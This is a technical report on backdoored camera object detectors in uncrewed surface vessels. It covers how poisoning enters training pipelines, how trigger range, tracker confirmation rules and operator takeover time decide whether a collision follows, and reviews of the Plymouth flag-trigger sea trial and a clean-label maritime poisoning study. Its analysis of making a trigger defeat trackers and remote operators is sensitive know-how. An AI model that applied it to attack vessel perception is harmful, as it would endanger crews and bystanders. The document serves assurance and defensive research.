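# Backdoored perception on autonomous surface vessels: collision risk and assurance

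## How an uncrewed vessel sees other craft, and what a backdoor is

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship with no one aboard. Software steers it, a person steers it remotely, or the two share control. Operators use USVs for hydrographic surveys, environmental monitoring, search and rescue, and military reconnaissance. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, uses a broader term, maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), for any ship that can operate independently of people to varying degrees. It has drawn up a MASS Code for these ships.

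Many uncrewed vessels rely on a camera and a trained image model for much of their look-out, since cameras are cheap, easy to fit and capture a lot of detail. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker adds to such a model by tampering with its training. The model works normally until a particular visual cue appears in front of the camera, and then it fails in the way the attacker chose. How serious the failure is depends on how the rest of the vessel uses the model's output.

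### One boat, from the lens to the rudder

When a motorboat comes into view a kilometre from a USV, the camera records it as a flat image, which is good for telling a motorboat from a buoy but poor for telling how far away it is. Radar measures range by timing the echoes of its radio pulses, and it also measures bearing, but it gives little idea of what the object is. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the range resolution of common X-band ship radar as 1 to 15 metres and its bearing resolution as half a degree to one degree.

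With the automatic identification system (AIS), the other vessel broadcasts its own identity, position, course and speed by radio. Weather hardly affects AIS, but it depends entirely on the other vessel's equipment. Larger commercial vessels must carry Class A transmitters, as Holst, Gülsoylu and Frintrop (2025) explain in *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data*, while the Class B sets meant for smaller vessels transmit less often and at lower power. A small motorboat may carry neither and return only a faint radar echo, so the uncrewed vessel must rely mainly on its camera to detect it.

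The camera's images go to an object detector, a neural network that finds and labels objects. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) writes the detector's output as a list of triples: a box, a class and a confidence score. For the motorboat, that might be a rectangle around the hull, the label "boat" and a score of 0.87. To grade a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes drawn by people. Two boxes match if they have the same class and overlap enough, commonly when the area they share is at least half the total area they cover. The usual summary figure is mean average precision (mAP), an average over the classes that is higher when the detector finds more of the objects and lower when it raises more false alarms.

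One box in one frame is not enough to steer by, so a tracker links boxes from successive frames into a track, the system's running estimate of where the other boat is and how it is moving. In the common design, tracking-by-detection, the tracker predicts where the boat should appear next, looks for a new, similar-looking box near that spot, and corrects its estimate. Without boxes, it cannot form a camera track. Liu and colleagues also describe trackers that don't need a detector in every frame, though these generally need the target to be marked in the first one.

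Software can then merge the camera's track with radar and AIS data, but the sensors are not always independent. Dalhaug, Stahl and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels*, used lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to track a kayak and a day cruiser on a collision path with a prototype autonomous ferry. They first built a map of the dock from the lidar data, using a camera network to remove anything that looked like a boat so that moored boats would not become part of the map. In such a design, a boat that the camera network misses could presumably be mapped as part of the dock.

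Given a track, the system estimates collision risk. The two standard quantities are the distance at the closest point of approach, meaning how near the vessels will come if both hold course and speed, and the time left until that moment. Write **r** for the boat's position relative to the USV and **v** for its velocity relative to the USV. Then

$$t_{\mathrm{CPA}} = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^{2}}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{CPA}} = \left|\,\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}\,t_{\mathrm{CPA}}\right|$$

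Say the USV is heading north at 8 metres per second, about 16 knots. The motorboat is 600 metres to the east and 800 metres to the north, heading west at 6 metres per second. Relative to the USV, it moves 6 metres west and 8 metres south every second. The formula gives a time of 100 seconds and a distance of zero, so they will collide. Until then, the boat stays on the same compass bearing from the USV and appears larger as it approaches.

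The last stage is the manoeuvre. Some planners encode the traffic rules directly, some simulate candidate courses and choose among them, and some learn a policy from simulated encounters. *Solgenia* (2025) gives a simple example from a test vessel for autonomous water taxis. The controller slows the vessel once a tracked obstacle comes within a safety distance, and in the extreme case stops advancing along the route and holds position. This design assumes that obstacles mostly come into view at a distance and approach gradually, leaving time to brake smoothly. That assumption fails when the detector picks up a boat late, however good the controller is.

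### What the rules require, and what a remote operator can do

The 1972 international rules for preventing collisions at sea (COLREG) set the standard the whole chain has to meet. Rule 5, in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate" to the conditions, so that it can fully appraise the risk of collision. Under Rule 8, avoiding action must, if circumstances allow, be positive, early, and large enough for the other vessel to notice by eye or on radar. Vessels should avoid a series of small alterations. The action must lead to passing at a safe distance, and a vessel that needs more time to assess the situation must slow down or stop.

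Rule 7, which falls between them, is short but important for a faulty detector. It requires a vessel to presume a risk of collision if the bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change, as in the example above, and also whenever there is any doubt. But if a system has no bounding box, track or radar echo for the other vessel, nothing triggers the requirement about doubt.

A person ashore may question the detector's findings. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) describes how this works on Bauza, an experimental USV of the University of Plymouth and the Royal Navy. An operator in a remote operations centre (ROC) commands the vessel over a Starlink satellite link and can watch the front camera's view, overlaid with the detector's findings and confidence values. When the link drops out, sometimes for long periods,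 an onboard module takes over using the same detector. The vessel then continues its mission unless the detector finds something, in which case it stops and loiters until the link returns.

So the same model draws the operator's overlay and determines what the vessel does when the link is lost. While the link is up, a boat the model misses has no box around it but is still in the picture, and an attentive operator might well spot it. Once the link drops, the vessel keeps going as if the sea were empty.

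### How a detector learns, and from whose data

Developers train a detector on images in which people have drawn a box around each object and given it a class. The training program repeatedly compares the network's boxes with the human ones, computes an error and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce it. The network's ability to recognize boats comes entirely from this process. If boats bearing a certain mark are given the wrong class in the training images, the network will learn that class as readily as it learns the correct ones.

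Few developers train a vessel detector from scratch. COCO, a large public dataset of everyday photographs, includes a "boat" class, so detectors already trained on it can find vessels without further training. Holst and colleagues got an mAP of 0.80 on vessels in images from the River Elbe with one such general-purpose model, YOLOX-X. General-purpose models can lose accuracy at sea, though, so developers usually fine-tune them, which means training the public model further on maritime images. Liu and colleagues describe a test of 14 trackers on maritime video in which the general-purpose ones did worse than usual and fine-tuning helped.

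Fine-tuning can require few labelled images. *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) adapted a detector to a single marina with 220 labelled images, after which about 95% of its detections were correct and it found about 90% of the boats. This does not prepare a detector for other settings, and a vessel that has to work in many harbours needs many kinds of image, which are hard to collect. In *MMUSV-Sim*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain that trials with several USVs need instrumented vessels and close coordination, that nobody controls the weather or the surrounding traffic, and that safety limits which encounters a team can stage.

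Hence the pull towards other people's material, which can enter at several points:

- Public datasets. *WUTDet* (2026) offers 100,576 images with 381,378 labelled ships, far more than most USV teams could collect.
- Images scraped from the web.
- Artificial images. *Neptune-X* (2025) reports mAP gains of 7–10% from adding AI-generated maritime scenes to the training set, and Li and colleagues found simulated scenes useful for training a model before it meets real ones.
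- Pretrained weights, which arrive as a finished file whose training history the user may have no way of checking.
- Hired services. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, point to outsourced training and cloud infrastructure, and labelling contractors belong here too.

Bauza's detector used several of these at once. Its developers started from a public pretrained YOLOv8 model and trained it in the cloud on images they had partly scraped and partly collected themselves. They labelled the images in-house. Walter and colleagues consider that this lowers the risk without removing it, and their own sea trial used a deliberately poisoned version of the model.

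In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) says that an attacker with modest funds could control a fraction of a public training set, but that poisoning is hard to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training. The documented cases NIST lists are a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from what the public sent them. An outsider has fewer chances to poison a ship's detector that a team trains ashore and then freezes, and most of those chances come through the routes described above.

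### Poisoning, triggers and how researchers measure them

NIST uses "poisoning" for any attack on the training stage. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters some training examples, while in model poisoning the attacker changes the model itself, for instance by supplying doctored weights. Either can leave a backdoor, and whatever activates the backdoor is called its trigger. In the 2017 work that introduced the idea, the trigger was a small patch added to an image. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses a spatial relation between objects, so no single object looks out of place.

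According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the model's inputs once it is in use. At sea, an attacker has to tamper with the model months in advance and then get the trigger in front of the right camera, unless the trigger is something that appears on the water anyway.

A triggered detector can fail in more ways than an image classifier. Zeng and colleagues distinguish misclassification, where the detector boxes an object correctly but gives it the wrong label; disappearance, where it fails to box an object; and generation, where it draws a box where there is no object.

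The poisoning rate, which recurs in the experiments, is the share of training examples that the attacker tampered with. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) used 5% in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, which would be about 5,000 images in a dataset the size of WUTDet. They found that a higher rate made the attack stronger but also hurt the model's ordinary performance, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has reason to keep the rate low.

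A backdoored model's performance on inputs without the trigger is called its clean accuracy. One of the backdoored detectors from Luo and colleagues had a clean mAP of 36.9, compared with 37.4 for the same design trained on untampered data. An acceptance test is unlikely to reject a model over a difference of half a point.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model makes the error the attacker intended. This rate can be misleading for detectors, because a detector can put two boxes with different classes on one object. Dunnett and colleagues re-ran an earlier misclassification attack that scored 99% by the usual count on one detector. They found that the detector also output the object's true class in about 76% of cases. Such an attack might not change the behaviour of a vessel that treats every obstacle alike.

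### What a backdoor is not

An adversarial patch is the easiest thing to mistake for a backdoor, since both attacks may use a printed pattern on the side of a boat. The patch works against a model that nobody has tampered with. Its maker searches for a pattern that exploits weaknesses the model picked up in normal training. NIST classifies this as evasion, an attack on a deployed model. Clean data and a trusted supply chain protect against backdoors but do little against patches, because many model designs are susceptible to them.

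Spoofing feeds a vessel false signals without altering its image model. An attacker can broadcast a false AIS message that invents a ship or moves a real one, or send false satellite positioning signals so that a vessel misjudges where it is. Because AIS positions come from satellite positioning, one false satellite signal can corrupt both. A sound camera model would still draw its box around the real boat, and comparing its detections with the spoofed data might reveal the attack.

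Detectors also make ordinary errors without any attacker. The marina detector, for example, missed about one in ten boats. NIST leaves this kind of inaccuracy out of its taxonomy. Such misses tend to occur under conditions that engineers know about, such as glare, haze, distance and small targets, and a large enough set of test images will show roughly how often they happen. The test images almost certainly lack the trigger that causes a backdoor's misses, so they would not reveal those.

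Backdoors can be hard to distinguish from ordinary flaws in a trained model. NIST cites a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. A detector might miss boats with a certain striped cover because someone planted the association, or because the only striped covers in its training set were on piles of dock equipment. An investigator could not tell which from the missed boat alone, and would need the training data and a record of where it came from.

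## How a hidden trigger could lead to a collision

A detector's error can cause harm only if it affects how the vessel steers. The tracker may smooth the error out, another sensor may contradict it, or the person steering the other boat may turn away. This section works out when all three safeguards would fail by applying published engineering work on trackers and planners to an encounter with invented numbers. Because the numbers are invented rather than measured, the analysis identifies the conditions for a collision but doesn't estimate its probability.

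### What the planner does with a wrong detection

A backdoored detector can miss a boat, mislabel one or report one that isn't there, the three failures that Zeng and colleagues distinguish. It can also put a boat in the wrong place. One backdoor can cause several of these failures at once. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) cites an attack called Detector Collapse that makes a detector mislabel objects, miss them and report nonexistent ones across the whole scene.

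When the detector fails to report a boat, the planner does not try to avoid it, and the vessel holds its course and speed. A second sensor does not always help. On the test vessel *Solgenia*, bounding boxes from the camera images determine which lidar points belong to an obstacle, so a boat without a box would presumably be missing from the lidar tracking too, even though the laser beams hit it. The miss is harmless if the two craft would have passed well clear anyway, or if the planner receives an independent radar track of the boat.

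Misclassifying another vessel often does not change how the autonomous vessel responds. The planner in *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) scores a situation on the distance and time of closest approach, relative velocity, distance to shore, depth, traffic density and whether the course ahead runs aground. It does not use the other vessel's type. Solgenia uses the class only to choose the obstacle's shape, a cylinder for motorboats and a cone for sailing boats.

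A wrong class label matters once the planner treats classes differently, as a full version of the traffic rules would require. Under Rule 18, reprinted in NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 8, Navigation Rules* (2026), a vessel under power must keep out of the way of a sailing vessel. If both vessels are under power, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way. Suppose a yacht under sail approaches from the USV's port side and the detector labels it a motorboat. The planner would then give the USV priority and hold its course, while the yacht's skipper also holds course, expecting the USV to turn.

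A wrong label is more dangerous if it makes the planner ignore the object. Bauza responds in the same way to every object, but Walter and colleagues point out that a later version might not change course for a sea bird. If that version labelled a tanker "bird", it might not change course for the tanker either.

At sea, an error of a few pixels in a boat's position in the image can change its estimated distance by hundreds of metres. One of Solgenia's methods estimates range from the line where a hull meets the water. For a camera 2 metres above flat water with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that line lies about 2,000/*d* pixels below the horizon when the boat is *d* metres away. At 400 metres, that is 5 pixels, so an error of 2 pixels would put the boat at about 667 or 286 metres, depending on the direction of the error. Other designs train the detector to output a distance, as *Approximate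 Supervised Object Distance Estimation on Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2025) proposes. Tampered training labels could presumably corrupt that distance directly.

For cars, *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups distance errors by their effect. An object wrongly placed at a safe distance acts like a miss, and one wrongly placed too close acts like a false alarm. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) notes that a large position error can be both, with the real object missed and a ghost object detected elsewhere.

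How much harm a false range does depends on what the planner calculates from it. If the model doubles every range but gets the bearing right, the relative position and relative velocity both double. The time to closest approach is unchanged and a closest distance of zero stays zero, so a planner that relies on those two quantities still detects the collision course. A controller that acts at fixed distances is more vulnerable. Solgenia's controller slows at a predicted gap of 40 metres and holds position at 15. With every range doubled, such a controller would not begin to slow until the real gap was about 20 metres.

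If a trigger makes the perception system report a boat that isn't there, the planner brakes or turns unnecessarily. In open water, this causes a short delay. Trackers discard many brief false detections, and *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) shows one rejecting those caused by wakes and reflections. But a false detection caused by a backdoor could last as long as the trigger stays in view and so pass that filter. Unnecessary maneuvers become dangerous in traffic, where a vessel with priority must normally keep its course and speed and others plan around it. A USV that swerves in response to a false detection may cross another boat's path.

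### A head-on encounter at 20 knots

If a USV and a motorboat approach each other head-on at 10 knots each, the gap closes at 20 knots, or 10.3 metres per second. The detector would normally pick up the motorboat at 800 metres, about 78 seconds before the two would meet.

Rule 14 tells both vessels to turn to starboard. If the USV turns by 30 degrees at constant speed, it moves sideways at half that speed, about 2.6 metres per second, and needs 39 seconds to get 100 metres from its original line. To get that clearance without the other vessel turning, it should begin its turn when the two are roughly 400 metres apart.

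If the camera can read the trigger on the motorboat only inside 250 metres, the trigger comes too late to prevent the USV's turn. On the original courses, about 24 seconds would remain at that range, but the USV has already been turning for about 15 seconds and is about 40 metres off its line. A planner that heads straight back to its route whenever a track disappears could still undo the turn. To prevent the turn, the trigger has to work at the range where the vessel would normally act.

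The trigger also has to keep working as the motorboat gets closer. If the motorboat reappears at 250 metres and the USV turns at once, the USV can still gain about 65 metres of clearance. At 100 metres it can gain less than 30 metres, and the tracker and rudder both take time to respond before the turn takes effect.

Distance makes this hard for an attacker because the cue's width in the image is inversely proportional to range. With the same 1,000-pixel focal length, a cue 1 metre wide is 10 pixels wide at 100 metres, 4 at 250 and 2.5 at 400. However, Walter and colleagues saw a trigger work "from a significant distance" at sea.

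Whether the vessels collide also depends on what the motorboat does. In the ten head-on trials in *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026), each vessel planned half of the avoiding manoeuvre and predicted that the other would do the rest, and none of the trials ended in a collision. If the USV fails to detect the motorboat, the motorboat has to make the whole manoeuvre, and its helmsman has to realise this in time. A helmsman who expects the USV to do its share may well wait too long.

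The scenario above assumes that the motorboat carries the trigger. The trigger then stays with the boat and appears larger as the boat approaches, but the boat carrying it is also the one that gets hit. A trigger on a nearby buoy or moored boat can endanger someone with no part in the attack. *BadDet* (2022) distinguishes backdoors that change the detection of an object near the trigger from those that change detections throughout the image. Some triggers consist of an arrangement of neighbouring objects.

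When the trigger is on a nearby object, how long it stays in view depends on where that object is. Suppose it is on a buoy 300 metres ahead of the USV when the motorboat is 800 metres away. At 10 knots, the USV passes the buoy after 58 seconds, and the trigger leaves the forward camera's view. The motorboat is then about 200 metres away, with 19 seconds left before a collision, which is late but may still leave time to avoid it.

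### What a tracker changes

Hiding an object in most frames may not be enough to cause a collision. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested adversarial patches on stop signs. Patches need no backdoor, but in both cases the software that uses the detector's output has to cope with missed detections. The strongest patch hid the sign in 71% of frames, yet none of the patches made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25 to 35 miles per hour. The patches worked mostly at long range. Closer in, the detector found the sign often enough for the tracker to pick it up before the car reached its braking distance. Redesigning the patches for the range that mattered for braking raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points.

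Trackers commonly confirm a track only after a set number of detections within a set number of frames, a rule that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls M/N logic. A radar example in *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) uses three detections in four scans. Ship radar requires five in ten, according to *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* (2022).

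Return to the motorboat and suppose that its trigger hides it in 90% of frames, independently from one frame to the next. The tracker needs three detections in five frames. For any one window of five,

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.1)^{k}(0.9)^{5-k} \approx 0.0086$$

That is less than one chance in a hundred. But at five frames a second, the 78-second approach contains 78 separate windows, and the chance that at least one of them confirms the track is

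$$1-(1-0.0086)^{78} \approx 0.49$$

So with an attack success rate of 90% per frame, a tracker that checks separate windows of frames has about an even chance of confirming the boat at some point. If it instead rechecks the last five frames after every new one, the probability rises to about 0.80. But a confirmation is useful only in the first 39 seconds, before the vessel should begin its turn, and the probability of one in that time is about 0.29 with separate windows.

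This result depends heavily on the assumption that frames are independent. Frames a fifth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so a trigger that works in one will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, the trigger either works or fails for the whole approach, and the chance of confirmation falls from 0.49 to 0.10. If it works or fails in stretches of 20 seconds, there are about four stretches and the chance is about 0.34.

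Correlation can also hurt the attacker. If the trigger lapsed for a second at a time, each lapse would give the tracker five detections in a row, and over 78 seconds confirmation would be almost certain. Correlation helps the attacker only when it lasts for stretches longer than about 12 seconds. Sunlight, salt on the camera housing and the angle of a boat on a steady course usually change more slowly than that, so the real figure is probably lower than 0.49. A flapping flag or a choppy sea could raise it.

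A tracker can also lose a track after confirming it. When detections are missed, the tracker "coasts" by predicting the target's position, then deletes the track after too many misses. Ship radar declares a target lost after nine missed scans, and a worked road example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also uses nine misses, with five more leading to a crash. If the motorboat's tracker followed the same rule, a track confirmed by luck would last about 3 seconds on average before nine misses in a row ended it. One setting that Wang and colleagues tested allows 40 misses. At five frames a second, that would keep the track for more than two minutes on average, longer than the whole encounter. However, it would also keep false tracks for longer, and a long prediction without new detections may drift away from the real boat.

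Driving studies show that long gaps in detection matter. In the car-following simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if each gap was short enough. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) found that simply hiding an already tracked object was sure to work only if the object stayed hidden for longer than the tracker tolerates missed detections. Shorter gaps worked in up to about a quarter of cases, because the car turned during the gap and the reappearing object no longer matched the tracker's prediction. A small boat yawing in waves could lose track of objects in a similar way.

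Losing track of an object can delay the response even after the object is detected again. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated motorway driving in which the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. The controller treated the returning car as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. Collisions followed in 27.3% of runs. Boats close on obstacles more slowly than cars on a motorway, but they also take longer to respond.

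### Speed, traffic and the operator ashore

Closing speed determines how much time a given range provides:

| Closing speed | From 800 m | From 400 m | From 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 156 s | 78 s | 49 s |
| 20 knots | 78 s | 39 s | 24 s |
| 30 knots | 52 s | 26 s | 16 s |

Slowing down weakens the attack because a short-range trigger has to keep working for longer. Rule 6 already requires a safe speed that takes account of visibility, traffic density, stopping distance and the chance that radar will miss small craft. But if the vessel's software detects no boats nearby, there is less reason to slow down.

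Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and a vessel that has stopped can still be hit. If the motorboat reappears at 250 metres and the USV brakes at 0.2 metres per second squared, the USV takes 26 seconds to stop and covers 66 metres, while the motorboat covers 132. About 50 metres then remain between them. A motorboat that keeps coming will cross that distance in ten seconds, though stopping has given its helmsman some time to react.

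Dense traffic leaves a vessel less room to turn and less time to react. A narrow channel may not have 100 metres of clear water to starboard, and nearby boats block one another from view until late. More boats also increase the chance that a trigger on one boat will appear in the same image as another boat that the vessel could hit.

The operator ashore also needs time to step in. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites first experiments on highly automated inland vessels that suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simple scenarios. If the motorboat's reappearance at 250 metres alerts the operator, most of the remaining 24 seconds will pass before anyone has control. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulator experiment in which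 32 participants performed worse with 20 seconds available than with 60, and worse when supervising three vessels than one.

Loss of the remote link removes even that chance. The Dutch maritime research institute MARIN, which studied remote navigation on inland waterways, considers total loss of the connection a critical concern and concludes that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track. Bauza's fallback would not meet that requirement because it would depend on the backdoored detector.

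### The conditions for a collision

For a boat that vanishes from the detector's output, a collision requires all of the following:

1. The vessel is running a backdoored model.
2. The trigger is in the camera's view, large enough and well enough lit to work.
3. The two craft are on a collision course.
4. The trigger takes effect before the vessel would normally act, and its effect lasts until a turn or a stop can no longer help.
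5. The tracker has no usable track of the boat during that time.
6. No independent sensor gives the planner a track of its own.
7. No operator intervenes in time.
8. The other boat does not get out of the way.

A wrong class can lead to a collision only if the planner also treats the false class differently from the true one in a way that affects the risk of collision. A position error must be large enough to hide the risk or delay the response. An invented boat can cause a collision even if the USV and another craft were not already on a collision course, but only if there is something real in the water where the USV turns or stops.

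The eight conditions might be unlikely to coincide in an accidental fault, but an attacker can bring about several of them at once. Their probabilities therefore should not be multiplied as if they were independent. In the scenario that Walter and colleagues describe, the attacker waits to show the trigger until the vessel reaches a busy port entrance or a narrow channel, where other craft are close by and there is little room to turn.

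### One model on many vessels

Only the first condition on the list carries over from one vessel to the next. An operator with twenty identical USVs will probably install the same model file on all of them, so a backdoor in that file would be a common cause of failure. Copying a model between boats is easy. Walter and colleagues put an identical copy of the model used on Bauza on a much smaller boat, Yellow Tin, to make risky tests safer.

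A shared backdoor can make two vessels of the same fleet more likely to both fail to detect each other when they meet head-on. Suppose each fails to detect the other in one encounter in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both vessels fail in one encounter in 10,000. If a shared backdoor causes all of the failures, and both cameras have the trigger in view, both fail in about one in a hundred. Neither vessel can then compensate for the other's failure to manoeuvre.

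Sharing observations between vessels could help. In simulations by Li and colleagues, pooling lidar data from several USVs raised average precision by 28 percentage points for vessels 150 to 200 metres away, partly because another USV often had a closer or clearer view. The simulations used lidar detectors with no backdoor. If two vessels ran the same backdoored camera model, the second would add protection only if the trigger did not work from its position. Running a differently trained model on some vessels would make the second view more independent, provided the two models did not start from the same tampered weights or data.

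A shared trigger could also overload operators ashore. If it appears in several places at once, one operator may have to handle several failing vessels at the same time after planning for only one. Once somebody finds the backdoor, every vessel with the affected model file needs another way to keep a look-out until a clean replacement is ready.

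## Poisoning experiments on maritime systems

Only three published studies appear to have tested poisoning on a boat and ship detector, and the detector ran aboard a vessel in only one of them. That test, by a team at the University of Plymouth, ended in a collision. The other two studies used recorded video from Singapore and measured labeling errors.

### The Plymouth trial

Walter and colleagues poisoned the detector used on Bauza, an experimental USV, while testing RED-AI, their framework for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. They targeted the "dropout protection module", the software that takes over when the satellite link fails. The module was a prototype still being tested. Its only sensor was a camera, nothing screened the incoming images, and it had no defences against attacks on AI. The team acknowledges that simple attacks worked partly for that reason.

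The experiments took place in the waters off Plymouth, at a NATO exercise in Portugal and in a laboratory. The riskier tests used the smaller boat, Yellow Tin, and a person kept manual control of the throttle at all times.

The trigger was a multicoloured flag. The poisoned model was meant to assign any vessel visibly displaying the flag to a separate class, "trigger", instead of labelling it a vessel. Two published photographs show the model classifying a vessel correctly without the flag and incorrectly with it. Walter and colleagues report that the USV behaved normally until the flag came into the camera's view, and that the wrong label then appeared immediately, even when the flag was far away. The USV hit the vessel it should have avoided. They do not specify which of their boats they used, though their safety precautions point to Yellow Tin.

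The paper also omits the number of runs, the attack success rate, the distance at which the flag began to work, the speed of the boat, the poisoning rate and the poisoned model's clean accuracy. The only scores it gives in connection with poisoning are for a separate network that looks for tampered images in a dataset. The team withheld part of its findings to protect confidential information and withheld the supporting data for security reasons, so the missing figures may well exist, but outsiders cannot check them.

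The trial shows that such an attack can succeed, but not how often. The result is still valuable because many attacks that work on stored images fail when a camera on a moving boat has to pick up the pattern through spray and glare, and this one worked in those conditions at least once.

The throttle is one feature of the set-up that weakens the experiment as a demonstration of a vessel steering itself into a collision. The module normally responds to a contact by stopping the boat. If the manual-throttle rule applied to this run, a person was controlling the speed as the boat closed on the other vessel, and the crash shows only that the detector reported nothing that would have made the software stop the boat.

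Walter and colleagues also report no control run in which an untampered model faced the same flag. A large, bright cloth across part of a boat might disrupt an untampered detector too, and the team did hide a boat from its untampered model by adding an adversarial patch to the image. But they had searched for a patch pattern that would work, while the flag was an ordinary one, so poisoning is a much more likely explanation. A single run with a clean copy of the model would have settled the question.

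### Why the boat hit a vessel that had a label

The paper appears inconsistent. Bauza's software stops for any object the model detects, so it should still have stopped for a vessel with the wrong label.

Walter and colleagues explain this in a brief bracketed remark that the class "trigger" "is undetected". Apparently the software that decides whether to stop did not count a box of that class as a contact. The model had misclassified the vessel, but the effect on the USV was the same as if the vessel had disappeared. Walter and colleagues do not explain at which step the software dropped the class. In another of their tests, a detection vanished because its confidence fell below a threshold of 0.3, but their account of the flag mentions only the class, not confidence.

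The attack worked because the USV's software had no response to the false class. If the flag had turned "vessel" into "buoy", the USV would have stopped as usual. Control software that stops for every box, even one with a class it does not recognise, would presumably have stopped here too. A developer who checked the model's list of classes might also have noticed one that did not belong. Neither precaution would help against a backdoor that suppresses the box entirely.

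### Size, brightness, sun and salt

The team's observations about conditions may be the most useful part of the trial for assessing the risk, since no laboratory study covers them. The team tried printed patches from A4 paper up to PVC sheets of 2 by 1 metres, and the larger ones worked from further away, as geometry predicts. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used in the earlier examples, the long side of an A4 sheet covers about 10 pixels at 30 metres and 3 at 100. A 2-metre sheet covers 10 pixels at 200 metres and 5 at 400, so it reaches any required pixel width from nearly seven times as far away.

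The designs ranged from rainbow colours to marine camouflage, and the bright, conspicuous ones caused errors over greater distances. This limits an attacker somewhat, because an operator watching the camera feed is also more likely to notice a bright pattern. But boats often carry flags and coloured covers, so an operator with no reason for suspicion would probably not find the pattern unusual.

The team identifies the sun's position as a key variable. The model detected the trigger more consistently when the sun was behind the USV and lit the side of the flag facing the camera. When the camera faces the sun, the flag is closer to a silhouette and loses most of its colour.

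Salt on the camera housing and drops of water made the trigger less effective, but they also made the detector worse at classifying ordinary vessels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues similarly found, in *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, that detectors for surface vessels are often susceptible to blur, noise, weather and occlusion. A dirty lens therefore offers little protection, because it may stop the model from detecting the boat as well as from recognising the flag.

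This trigger therefore worked most reliably in good light through a clean lens, when the detector should also perform best. Repeatedly missing a large, well-lit boat in clear weather would be odd enough for a camera model to justify looking for another cause.

Walter and colleagues report no measurements of these effects. They call for a study of patch size, printing material, sun position, sea conditions and reflections, which they considered beyond the scope of their work. Without such a study, it is unknown whether their flag would have worked at 400 metres, the range at which the USV in the earlier head-on example had to begin its turn. A small, slow-moving boat can turn or stop in far less space, so even a short-range trigger could have made Yellow Tin hit something.

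### Poisoned images with honest labels

In the second experiment from 2023, *Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection in Maritime Autonomous*, Lee and Lee (2023) described a scenario in which pirates approach a ship whose detector mistakes their boat for a ferry. They tested the idea without a flag or a boat, using a clean-label attack, in which the tampered training images keep their correct labels and look normal to a person. The tampering affects how the network represents those images internally, so it learns to confuse one particular scene with another class.

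Lee and Lee trained a YOLOv5 detector on seven object classes, using a mixture of clean and poisoned images. On ordinary test images, it reached an mAP of 0.858 over all classes and 0.937 for boats, though it found fewer than half of the kayaks. Those mAP scores would have given a buyer no cause for alarm. They then ran the detector on two video clips. It misclassified the boat in all 168 frames of one clip. In the other, which had 528 frames, it misclassified nothing and missed the object twice.

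A backdoor with a reusable trigger would not normally produce such a split. An attacker can carry the Plymouth flag to another boat or harbour, and the model should respond to it there as well. Lee and Lee's attack has no portable trigger. In their scenario, the attacker films an approach, prepares the poisoned images from its frames, and must later approach in a similar place for the model to make its mistake. This is targeted poisoning, in which the attacker chooses before training which images the model will get wrong, and the model should still handle other images of boats correctly. The results are what one would expect from an attack aimed only at the shorter clip.

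The two clips have consecutive file numbers, MVI_1469 and MVI_1470, which suggests they were filmed close together. If so, a modest change of scene may have been enough to make the attack fail. An approaching pirate cannot choose the light, the sea state or the ship's heading, so it could be difficult to match the original footage closely enough for the attack to work.

A score of 168 out of 168 looks overwhelming, but the frames of one clip are not separate trials. At 30 frames a second, 168 of them last less than six seconds and show nearly the same picture. The difference this makes is easy to calculate. When all of *n* independent attempts succeed, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is

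$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/n}$$

For *n* = 168 this gives 97.8%, and for *n* = 1 it gives 2.5%. The clip should count as one attempt, and one success is compatible with an attack that nearly always works or one that seldom does. Lee and Lee describe their conditions as limited and claim only to have confirmed that the vulnerability exists, which is a fair conclusion from two clips.

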